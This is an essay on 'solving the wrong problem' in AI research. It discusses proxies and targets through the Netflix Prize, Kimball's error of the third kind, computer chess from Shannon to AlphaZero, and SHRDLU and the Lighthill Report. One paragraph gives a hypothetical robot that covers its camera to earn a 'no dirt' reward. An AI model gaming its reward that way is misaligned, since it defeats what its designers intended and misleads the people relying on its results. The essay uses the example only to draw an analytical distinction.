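# Solving the wrong problem in research on artificial general intelligence

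## What it means to solve the wrong problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Nobody knows how to work on that directly, so researchers work on something narrower, such as a game or a test, and trust that success there will either show general intelligence or bring it closer. If they are wrong, they can succeed completely at the narrow task without doing either. Some of the clearest cases of this failure come from outside AI.

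In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could make Cinematch, its system for predicting customers' film ratings, 10% more accurate. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), written from inside Netflix, explains that the company wanted better recommendations but settled on a "proxy question" that was easier to measure, which was how far the predicted rating fell from the one the customer gave. (The exact measure was root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss.) Thousands of teams entered, and one eventually passed the 10% target by blending hundreds of predictive models. Netflix tried some of the new methods in the winning entry but decided not to use them, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort and the company's interest had by then moved beyond predicting ratings. A predicted rating turned out to be one ingredient of a good recommendation,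 alongside popularity, novelty, context and several others.

### The error of the third kind

Statisticians commonly distinguish two kinds of error, finding an effect that is not there and missing one that is. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957), a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named a third, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He called this definition almost ludicrous, and thought that nearly all consultants had made the error.

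One of his cases concerns an engineer studying corrosion, who wanted the distribution of particle sizes in some material. The engineer brought a busy statistician a list of nineteen diameters, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not detect smaller particles. He asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the distribution, assuming it was normal (bell-shaped). The statistician gave him a reprint on the standard treatment for samples that lack one end, and both men were satisfied. But when the engineer did the calculations, one of his statistics fell far outside the printed table he needed. He found no mistakes in his arithmetic and reluctantly went back to the statistician.

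The nineteen diameters turned out to be settings, not measurements of individual particles. The engineer had suspended his material in a liquid and let it settle. Big particles sink faster, so each elapsed time corresponds to a diameter, and the measurement at that time gives the percentage of particles larger than that diameter. These percentages were the data, and they call for a different technique, probit analysis, in which the missing small particles hardly matter. The reprint was correct, but it dealt with random samples of particles, which the engineer did not have. Kimball thought a careful look at the list should have revealed this. Its last ten values run from 1.6 to 0.7 in even steps of 0.1, which would be unlikely in a random sample.

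Kimball blamed most such errors on poor communication. The client asks a question that has little bearing on the real problem, and the consultant answers it as asked. In AI, researchers usually set the question themselves, and there may be no client to come back with a result that exposes the mistake.

Seventeen years later, in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the idea as the probability of having solved a wrong problem when one should have solved the right one. To make this precise, they proposed describing the same situation in several basic ways and working out how the value of a given state changes between descriptions. Roughly, the more the value changes, the more it matters to choose the right description.

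In *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, Adams and Hester (2013) say that people solve a problem correctly only if they formulate it properly, then analyse it properly, then act properly, so the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. For example, a hypothetical team that is 95% reliable at both analysis and action, but has only an even chance of having picked the right problem, would be right about 45% of the time. Even perfect analysis and action would raise that only to 50%. Ordinary statistics supplies the error rates for the analysis, but Adams and Hester concede that the chance of a wrong formulation "may prove to be difficult to estimate".

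It is hard to estimate how often people solve the wrong problem because, as Kimball pointed out, the only errors of this kind that anyone hears about are the ones somebody corrected. If the statistic had fallen inside the table, his engineer would probably have reported a mean and a variance, and the error would have gone unnoticed. The error is even harder to detect from inside a project, because progress reports track the problem the project chose. A Netflix contestant who watched the prediction error fall could not tell from that number whether anyone's recommendations were getting better. The method of Mitroff and Featheringham also needs a set of rival descriptions to compare, and a team committed to one description may not have the right one in its set. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, a management-science paper on the same error, recommends a dialectical procedure as a remedy, which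 helps only if somebody is there to argue for the other formulation.

People may also disagree about what the right problem was, so calling a problem the wrong one requires first saying what solving it was for. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, retells a fable about an office building with slow lifts and tenants who threaten to leave. Consulting engineers propose more lifts, faster lifts or computerised control, but the manager finds that the rents would not cover any of these. Then a junior employee suggests putting full-length mirrors in the lift lobbies. People look at themselves and each other, the wait seems shorter, and the trouble ends. Dunn counts the mirrors as the answer to the right problem, boredom, and the engineers' formulation as an error of the third kind. That seems fair given the manager's purpose, which was to keep the tenants. A tenant who kept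 arriving late for meetings might disagree, since the lifts were as slow as before.

### Targets, proxies and two claims

The *target* of a research programme is what its researchers ultimately want to achieve, such as a machine with general intelligence or common sense. The *proxy problem* is the narrower, workable problem they tackle in its place. For Netflix, better recommendations were the target and rating prediction was the proxy. There is nothing wrong with using a proxy, and for a hard enough question there may be no alternative. But the connection between proxy and target matters, and people tend to conflate two distinct assumptions about it.

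The *test claim* is that a system that solves the proxy problem must have the target ability. The *route claim* is that the methods developed for the proxy problem will extend to the target.

The test claim held up poorly at Netflix, since a lower rating error did not amount to a better recommender. The route claim held up better, because the contest produced algorithms that the company used. A year into the contest, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, which it said took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix took the two strongest. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network. Netflix had to rework both because the contestants had designed them for 100 million ratings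 and it had more than 5 billion, but Amatriain reports that both were still part of the recommendation engine in 2013.

Even when solving the proxy would prove the ability, a method can make progress on the proxy without leading to the ability. Suppose that translating any text as well as a good human translator does require understanding it. A program that swaps words using a dictionary will improve quickly at first but stall before reaching that standard, and little in it will help with the rest of the job.

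| | Test claim holds | Test claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Route claim holds** | Solving the proxy proves the ability, and the methods lead there. Every programme hopes for this. | Solving the proxy proves little, but the methods turn out useful for the target (matrix factorisation at Netflix). |
| **Route claim fails** | Solving the proxy would prove the ability, but the methods that make early progress stall (dictionary translation, on the supposition above). | Solving the proxy proves little, and the methods are of no use beyond it. |

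Most arguments about wrong problems in AI concern either the claim that solving a problem demonstrates general intelligence or the claim that working on it teaches researchers something useful. Evidence against one claim is often no evidence against the other. A critic who shows that a champion game-playing program lacks general intelligence has refuted the first claim, but someone who built the program to learn about search or learning may never have made it.

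### How AI came to depend on proxies

AI research has been at risk of solving the wrong problem since its first document. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They listed seven topics, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and "neuron nets", and expected a significant advance on one or more of them within the summer.

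In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks complains that the proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence" without describing what human intelligence is. This is a little unfair, because according to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), the full document defines "the AI problem" as getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. But this definition is a way of recognising intelligence and leaves open what intelligence consists of. It also makes the test claim very tempting. A person who plays good chess can normally do many other things, such as hold a conversation or learn a new game from a description of the rules, so good chess is decent evidence of general ability in a person. A machine might play good chess without being able to do any of those other things.

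McCarthy and colleagues considered a problem well-defined if one could check mechanically whether a proposed answer was valid, which helps explain which problems the field then took up. A proof in logic and a checkmate meet that standard, but general intelligence does not. Hardware limits also favored such problems. As Brooks recounts, Alan Turing had already concluded in 1948 that the available sensors and motors might not be good enough for a machine that acted in the world like a person, and that games and cryptography were better places to begin. Brooks insists that researchers did not confuse such exercises with the aim. General intelligence "has always been the goal", he writes, and they chose simplified problems because they thought that progress there would matter for it. He thus describes these problems as a route to general intelligence but not as a test of it. He was writing as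 an insider decades later, so his account may be charitable.

*Symbolic AI*, dominant from the 1950s to the 1980s, builds systems out of symbols and rules that people write. An early success was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented at the Dartmouth meeting in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, it could prove elementary theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A *neural network* consists of simple units joined by adjustable connections. A training procedure runs the network on data and adjusts the connections to improve its output, so people don't write its rules. In *reinforcement learning*, which grew out of early game-playing programs, the system tries actions, and training adjusts it to favour those that earn a higher score. A *language model* is a neural network that developers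 first train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The Netflix Prize was in effect a benchmark that offered prize money. Researchers may use a trained system's score both to judge the system and to shape it.

Researchers still dispute the definition of AGI, and even the broader field of AI has never had a single target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four candidates from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The choice of target affects which proxies look sensible. For example, a chess program that wins by examining far more positions than any person could is a fair step towards acting rationally, at least at chess, but a poor one towards thinking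 like a human.

### Failures that are something else

Sometimes researchers choose the right problem and fail to solve it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped how they connect. As of 2018, Brooks noted, nobody could simulate how those neurons produce much of the worm's behaviour. But a worm is an animal, so it is hard to see how researchers who wanted to know how animals generate behaviour were working on the wrong problem.

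Researchers can also pick the right problem and handle it badly. Adams and Hester label this separately, and give the example of a doctor who diagnoses correctly and prescribes the right drug, but whose patient ends up worse off from the side effects than from the original symptoms. The distinction is not always clear. Kimball included among his own cases of solving the wrong problem a biometrician who ran a correct test on a geneticist's experiment but ignored a second experiment, about twice the size, which the geneticist had mentioned in passing. The first experiment alone left the geneticist in doubt, but the two together settled the matter for him. Kimball admitted that the answer in such cases is often a right answer to the right problem, though not the best available, which makes this a problem solved badly.

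Solving the wrong problem is most easily confused with training a model that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Suppose engineers want a robot to keep a room clean, and they reward it in training whenever its camera detects no dirt. The robot may learn to cover the camera. The two failures are similar because the reward stood in for a clean room much as a proxy problem stands in for a target problem. But the engineers had the right goal, and the robot learned a different one. Solving the wrong problem, an error of the third kind, can happen even when a machine does exactly what its makers intended. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did what its makers built it to do, and any mistake was in what people concluded from the win.

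## Chess: a task that did not need general intelligence

People drew large conclusions from Deep Blue's win because people need intelligence to play chess well, which is also partly why early AI researchers chose chess. But a computer may be able to do such a task easily by a method that people can't use because they calculate too slowly or forget too much. Similarly, a pocket calculator can do long division without the years of schooling that people need.

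### The case for chess

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He gave four reasons for starting with chess: its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, it suits a digital machine, and people generally believe that playing it skilfully requires thinking. A solution would therefore force them either to admit that a machine can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", though Shannon did not say which he expected.

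He also hoped that chess would serve as a "wedge" for more important problems, and listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones that translate languages, route telephone calls and orchestrate melodies. In *A Chess-Playing Machine*, his article for Scientific American the same year, he called the chess problem unimportant and said the purpose was to develop techniques for practical use. This was the route claim, but he also made a modest version of the test claim, saying that games against people would measure the machine's ability "in this type of reasoning".

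Herbert Simon made a bolder claim. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of the field, quotes him as saying that whoever built a successful chess program would apparently have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But when Simon, Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw described their own chess program in 1958, they added the condition that the machine should make good moves for the right reasons, as they were trying to simulate human thought. Winning games isn't enough to meet this condition, which makes chess a much more plausible test of intelligence, since a machine that chose its moves as people do would have at least some of the mental abilities that people use elsewhere.

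The best-known defence of chess came from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at a physics institute in Moscow, who called it "the Drosophila of artificial intelligence", after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. John McCarthy, the first-named author of the Dartmouth proposal, made the phrase famous. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), he wrote that Kronrod may have used it to placate physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a year-long telegraph match against Stanford. (McCarthy thought the remark probably dated from 1966, though he and Ensmenger elsewhere give 1965.) McCarthy imagined a critic telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to work on elephants because they are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have answered that flies breed a new generation in two weeks, cost little to feed and live by the thousand in a bottle.

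Kronrod's analogy supports only the route claim. Geneticists studied flies to learn about inheritance, and a better fly was never the point.

### How a program searches a game

A chess program needs a way to score a position. Shannon's illustrative formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and for how many moves each side has available. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White. The score is crude, and useless in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program looks ahead before applying it.

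To look ahead, the program builds a tree of every legal move from the current position, every reply to each, and so on. Shannon estimated that following every line to the end of the game would mean about 10^120 variations, so the program has to stop at some depth and score the positions it reaches.

It then works backwards by a procedure called *minimax*. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine final positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score among its three replies. These scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move worth +1. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this level by level, taking the minimum where Black is to move and the maximum where White is.

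Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because a typical position has about 35 legal moves. Looking four half-moves ahead, two by each side, leads to 35^4, or about 1.5 million, final positions, and each further half-move multiplies that number by about 35.

*Alpha-beta pruning* avoids much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose that in Shannon's example the program has already found that one move is worth +1. It turns to the next move, and the first reply it examines happens to be the one that scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse after this move, and White already has something better. The other two replies can't change that, so the program skips them. If it is equally lucky with White's remaining move, it will have scored 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions instead of 9. (Alpha and beta are the two running bounds, the score White is already sure of and the score Black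 can already hold White to.)

How much of the tree the program can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves, and it skips the most when it always tries the best one first. According to *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986), Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore gave the most elegant proof of how small the tree then becomes. With 35 moves in each position and a search four half-moves deep, it has 35^2 + 35^2 − 1 = 2,449 final positions, roughly one six-hundredth of the number in the full tree.

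There are two squares because the program has to establish both a lower and an upper limit on White's score. For the lower limit, it must examine one good White move at each turn but every Black reply, which makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 positions. The upper limit requires every White move but only one good Black reply to each, which makes 35 × 1 × 35 × 1. The −1 is there because one line of play belongs to both sets and would otherwise be counted twice.

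### Speed in place of understanding

Ensmenger points out that only the scoring formula requires real knowledge of chess. Everything else is mechanical, so a programmer with no new ideas about chess could still get a stronger player by running the same program on a faster computer. With ideal pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or roughly 6, so a thousandfold increase in speed allows nearly four extra half-moves. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) that one of his original goals for an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if an existing class of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster.

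Shannon had predicted that this approach, which searches every line to a fixed depth, would be slow and weak. He called such a program "type A". Searching three moves by each side already meant examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond each. He preferred a "type B" program, which would explore only the more promising lines and follow them until the position was quiet. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which a chess master thought aloud while choosing a move and considered 44 positions. But Shannon did not want to copy people closely. He thought a computer should rely more on calculation than a person does, because it was good at calculation.

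In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, and the win came thirty years after that deadline. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move, while the master examined 44. The comparison is a little unfair, because a master who thinks aloud can report only the positions he is aware of, but he would have to examine billions more unconsciously to close the gap.

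### Racing fruit flies

In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in Science the month after the match, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would be if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding *Drosophila* for racing. He wrote, "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

He listed three things human players do that programs would need for harder problems than chess:

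- People consider only some of the legal moves. Early programs did this too, but programmers dropped it around 1969 because the programs sometimes threw out good moves.
- People notice that a move is bad for the same reason as a similar move elsewhere. An early Soviet program could do this, but later ones spent most of their time "rejecting the same moves millions of times apiece".
- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole.

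McCarthy illustrated the last point by suggesting a game of chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while existing kinds of programs could not search it deeply.

McCarthy had found an even better illustration at the 1989 world computer chess championship. Fifteen years earlier, the computer scientist Hans Berliner had used an endgame position to argue that programs needed a global strategy, since one that looked five half-moves ahead would miss the right plan. McCarthy asked some of the entrants to try the position. Every program solved it in three to twenty seconds, by brute force and by remembering positions it had already searched.

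McCarthy said a person solves the problem quite differently. White's king goes around the left of the pawns and captures one from behind. Black's king has to stay on a set of eight squares to stop another pawn from becoming a queen, but it doesn't matter which of them it visits. If White's king started further away and the plan took fourteen moves instead of ten, a person would find it no harder. He wanted a mathematical theory of such reasoning, using "condensed" trees in which one branch stands for a set of equivalent moves, but the programs had got the right answer without such a theory.

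McCarthy also proposed changing the contests. *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989) suggested that judges pick critical positions and see which program could answer questions about them by examining the fewest positions. In 1997 he proposed allowing one second per move on identical personal computers. Under either rule, programmers could no longer win with extra hardware and would need better ideas about chess or search. He also complained that chess programmers were either sportsmen or businessmen, and that neither had much reason to publish how their programs worked.

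Ensmenger's history helps explain why competition between programs came to dominate computer chess. Chess already had a written notation, a large literature, a numerical rating system and a calendar of tournaments, all of which programmers could borrow. Programs' ratings rose from year to year, while researchers working on language or deduction had no comparable progress to show. Such visible progress mattered a lot in the 1970s, when a hostile British review, the Lighthill report, led to cuts in AI funding. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned type B programs, which examined only selected moves. The Fredkin Prize, established in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The pursuit of ratings and victories was an early instance of Goodhart's law, the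 tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

Researchers used wins at chess to answer critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play MacHack, a newer program, and it beat him. An AI newsletter celebrated the result. But Ensmenger notes that Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player and that his wider criticism of AI did not depend on his skill at chess.

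It is less clear that AI lost much by focusing on brute-force chess. Ensmenger argues that it distracted researchers from more productive work, but he can't show what they would have found instead. McCarthy himself admitted that dropping selective search made the programs better, so anyone who wanted a strong chess program in 1975 was right to drop it. Some chess research did go the way McCarthy wanted, though it didn't win tournaments. He praised Barbara Liskov's 1968 thesis on endgames, whose program compared two positions to see whether one improved on the other, as chess books teach people to do.

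### Is a chess program a little bit intelligent?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott told his introductory AI class in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. After Deep Blue proved him wrong, McDermott (1997) agreed with critics in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. But he rejected the common argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that are not themselves intelligent, and that a brain's individual neurons are as blind as anything in Deep Blue.

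McDermott also distrusted people's reports of how they think. In his example, a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, which looks like insight. A computer that laboriously checked all 10,000 would look stupid, even if it chose the same move. He concluded that Deep Blue was "a 'little bit' intelligent", with a great deal of knowledge about a very narrow area.

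He compared the critics to someone who denies that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same comparison in 1996 to make nearly the opposite point, that a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as it can fly without flapping. The two men disagreed about whether "thinking" means a result or a way of getting it. On either view, the claim that chess is a test of general intelligence fails, because any thinking Deep Blue did was only about chess.

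A more awkward objection is that people always say this once a machine can do the task. They then stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the *AI effect*. A common summary, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". As early as 1950, Shannon allowed that people might respond to a chess machine by narrowing their idea of thinking.

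The objection is partly fair to raise against anyone who thought chess was the core of the human intellect and changed their mind on the day of the match. But changing one's mind can be reasonable. While every strong player was human, nobody could tell whether chess required other human abilities, and Deep Blue provided evidence that it did not.

The objection does not work against McCarthy. In his June 1989 draft, he thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would beat the world champion within ten years, but complained that chess had fulfilled its scientific promise "only to a small extent". He had therefore discounted the importance of the victory eight years before it happened. His later position was close to McDermott's. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) described intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood,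 and was willing to call programs that used those few "somewhat intelligent".

### From chess to Go

The route claim is harder to judge because it depends on which methods are meant. Alpha-beta pruning was of little use for other kinds of task, because it needs two opponents who take turns and a score that one wants to raise and the other to lower. Translating a sentence or orchestrating a melody involves neither. Marsland wrote in 1986, nearly thirty years after researchers described the technique, that chess programs were still its major application. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. He also quotes Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy, who worked in the field and thought it "unfortunate that computer chess was given such a powerful idea so early".

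Defenders of chess replied that basic research takes a long time to produce useful results. One of them, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, pointed out that breeding fruit flies had eventually led to genetic engineering, and expected chess to lead to the "knowledge engineering" of the future in the same way. Research on games did eventually produce useful results, but with a different game and different methods.

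Go has up to 361 legal moves in a position, so looking four half-moves ahead can lead to about 17 billion final positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. A formula for calculating who is winning is also very hard to write for Go. When Ensmenger published his history in 2011, the best Go programs played at the level of an advanced amateur, and some researchers hoped that working on the game would lead them to more general methods.

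In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to choose which moves to explore. DeepMind trained it first on games between human experts and then by reinforcement learning on games against itself. In 2017 AlphaZero used no human games. It started with only the rules and random play, and learned chess, shogi and Go well enough to beat the strongest existing programs. At chess it examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as the conventional program it defeated. In a 2018 editorial, Kasparov took AlphaZero as evidence that chess was still useful for studying cognition.

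AlphaZero's selective search is much closer to what McCarthy had asked for than Deep Blue's was, although training AlphaZero took thousands of specialised chips. McCarthy was right that Go would take more than fast search, but mostly wrong about what else it would take. He expected the answer to come from understanding how people play. He wrote that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go and that nobody knew how to make computers do it effectively. AlphaGo's networks may have learned to do something similar, but DeepMind's programmers never had to work out how.

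The idea of learning from play was as old as computer chess. Shannon considered a program that would adjust its scoring formula based on the results of its games, but decided that the available methods were not practical. At IBM, Arthur Samuel built a draughts program that improved with experience and described it in 1959. He chose draughts over chess because the simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. Games researchers therefore had a good approach early on, but other approaches won chess tournaments for the next few decades.

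DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's methods to problems outside board games. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices as a single-player game, and AlphaProof (2024) combined the approach with a language model to prove mathematical theorems. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train language models, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to work on games, since the technique also has roots in psychology and control theory. None of this supports the claim that chess is a test of general intelligence, because DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each game, and the version that had mastered chess could not play Go.

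## Simplified worlds that left out the hard part

Chess already had rules. Researchers who wanted machines to see, plan or use language had no such ready-made game, so from the 1960s many of them invented small artificial worlds in which a program could do these things. The most popular of these *microworlds* was the *blocks world*, a table top with a few coloured toy blocks on it.

Simplifying is ordinary scientific practice, and a physicist who ignores friction is usually not making a mistake. The risk is that researchers simplify a problem until a program can solve it, then treat the solution as progress on the original problem. Whether it is progress depends on what they took out, and it can be hard to see that they took out something difficult, because people do some of the hardest things without noticing.

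### A conversation about blocks

The best-known program for the blocks world was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, blamed the failure of early machine translation on computers' lack of knowledge about the subject being discussed. He thought linguists were little help, because they studied grammar apart from meaning and so were "asking the wrong questions". He wanted a program that used grammar, meaning and reasoning together at every step. He therefore needed a subject small enough that he could supply all the relevant knowledge.

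The user typed English sentences, and the program typed replies and moved blocks on a screen with a simulated hand. The conversation Winograd published is still impressive. In it, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then tells the program to build one, and it does.

The conversation opens with a command to pick up a big red block. The program moves a green block out of the way, picks up the red one and types "OK". Slightly simplified, it works like this:

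1. The program searches its data for an object that fits the description. Winograd's robot supposedly had an eye, but there was no camera. The program started with the type, colour, shape, size and exact position of every object in memory.
2. It calls a procedure for grasping, which requires the block to have nothing on top. The data include a statement that the red block supports the green one.
3. It therefore calls a procedure for getting rid of an object, which normally means putting it on the table. Another procedure uses the stored sizes and positions to find a big enough gap.
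4. Moving the green block means grasping it, so the program calls the grasping procedure again. Nothing is on top of the green block, so the hand can take it to the gap and let go.
5. The red block is now clear, and the hand grasps it and lifts it.

Winograd's program plans the whole sequence before it moves anything, and if one step proves impossible it goes back and tries another way. This is real planning, since Winograd did not script these particular moves. But he had already settled most of what a physical robot would have to find out. Objects in his world can't rotate. The hand grasps a block by moving to the centre of its top and switching on a "magnet", which marks the block as moving with the hand, so nothing slips. Each object rests on exactly one thing, the object or surface directly below its centre of gravity. Winograd admitted that this was an extreme simplification and that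 it prevented the program from recognising that a simple bridge has any support.

The program did badly on physical questions that he had not settled in advance. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example. When the user then told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. A person who has handled a pyramid knows that nothing will balance on its point.

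The blocks world was a reasonable choice for Winograd's own purpose, which was to study language. He said he had designed the blocks less as a realistic simulation than as something to talk about. But he also expected the work to extend beyond the blocks world. He wrote that the language programs did not depend on any special subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses, and he expected the grammar to grow to cover as much of English as he wanted. His colleagues at MIT had similar hopes. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, addressed to the Pentagon's research agency, had headings for more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU, for understanding stories and for vision outside the blocks world.

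### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published the next year with comments by four other scientists. The collection, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), is known as the *Lighthill Report*.

Lighthill singled out the *combinatorial explosion* as a general cause of the field's disappointments. The same multiplication of possibilities stops a chess program from looking ahead to the end of the game, but here the number of options at each step also grows with the number of facts the program has to consider. Five steps with 10 options each make 100,000 sequences, which a computer can search, while five steps with 1,000 options each make 10^15. A method that tries combinations of facts can therefore do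 well in a world with few facts and become useless in one with many.

Researchers coped by using *heuristics*, rules of thumb that direct the search towards promising options. Lighthill replied that people had to supply these, so a program's success mostly reflected how much its programmers knew about the subject. He thought the same of chess programs.

Lighthill gave SHRDLU its own postscript, in which he called Winograd's thesis exceptionally good and a pleasure to read. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for slow conversation about a table top. He also noticed how much the small world helped with ambiguity. For example, when the user tells SHRDLU to put the blue pyramid on the block in the box, this could mean the pyramid that is already on the block, or the block that is in the box. The program checked both readings against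 the scene, and only the second made sense. In a furnished house there would be far more to check, and several readings might survive. Lighthill predicted that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and studied heuristics because of it. He thought nobody could yet say how much heuristics could achieve, and called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith". His argument seems logically right. The explosion rules out blind search through a large body of knowledge, but people manage to use all that they know, so there must be another way to do it. That doesn't mean anyone in 1973 was close to finding it.

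Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, defended simplified problems. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight, knowing they are not aircraft. He also wrote that the council should leave the choice of problems to researchers, because choosing the right problem at the right moment was so much part of the art of research.

The wind tunnel is a good comparison, but engineers know from aerodynamics which quantities must match before results from a small model apply to a full-sized aircraft. AI researchers had no comparable theory for working out which results about a table of blocks would apply to a kitchen. Michie himself described the equivalent science for AI as primitive.

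The other two commentators disagreed about what such programs were for. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly sided with Lighthill. He joked that the middle ground between studying people and automating useful work was making machines do "complicated and useless things". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of Edinburgh, thought that AI was mainly valuable to psychology, because a theory's defects show up as soon as someone runs it as a program. He considered a working model of language comprehension the field's most impressive achievement. SHRDLU addressed a reasonable problem if the goal was a precise theory of how people understand sentences, regardless of its usefulness for robotics.

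Lighthill's main forecast held up. He reported that students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect a general system in the 20th century that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and none appeared. But he judged machine recognition of handwriting by the methods he saw in 1972, and wrote that it looked "completely out of reach". In the 1990s, neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for American banks.

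### Wishful names and unwritten programs

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976), himself an AI researcher, criticized the field's use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a procedure will do. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND persuades other people, and above all himself, that it understands. McDermott suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

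One of his targets was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell and Simon. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. Another was storing knowledge as links between labelled points, such as a link meaning that happiness is a state of mind. The later essay *Truly Part of You* repeats his test for this case. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073.

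SHRDLU's results on this test are mixed. Its data include a relation called #LIKE, along with a rule that the robot likes everything. Renaming the relation leaves only a rule that gives every object the same label. The relation #SUPPORT does better, because other procedures use it to decide what the hand must move first, and a patient reader could work out roughly what the name had meant. Winograd's commentary is more wishful than his code in places. When the user asks why the program did something, it looks up the larger goal that the action served. When it runs out of larger goals, it types "because you asked me to", a fixed reason Winograd attached to every typed command. He wrote that this record of goals gave the system "some understanding of its own motives".

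McDermott's other complaint was about programs that did not exist. A researcher builds a first version, finds its faults and describes a second version that would correct them, as if finding the faults had fixed them. Later researchers either avoid the problem because they assume somebody has solved it, or try to build on the second version and find that it does not exist. McDermott observed that Winograd had explored some of the complexity of language in detail, and that people now took it for granted that computers could converse in ordinary English, though nobody had written a program that could. He wanted researchers to publish careful accounts of their failures, because others could learn more from those.

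Both habits make the two-step error easier. An ambitious name hides how much the researcher left out of the problem, and a promised second version makes it look as if somebody has already restored the missing part. McDermott had "faith" that people in other fields had equally bad faults.

### Doing the abstraction by hand
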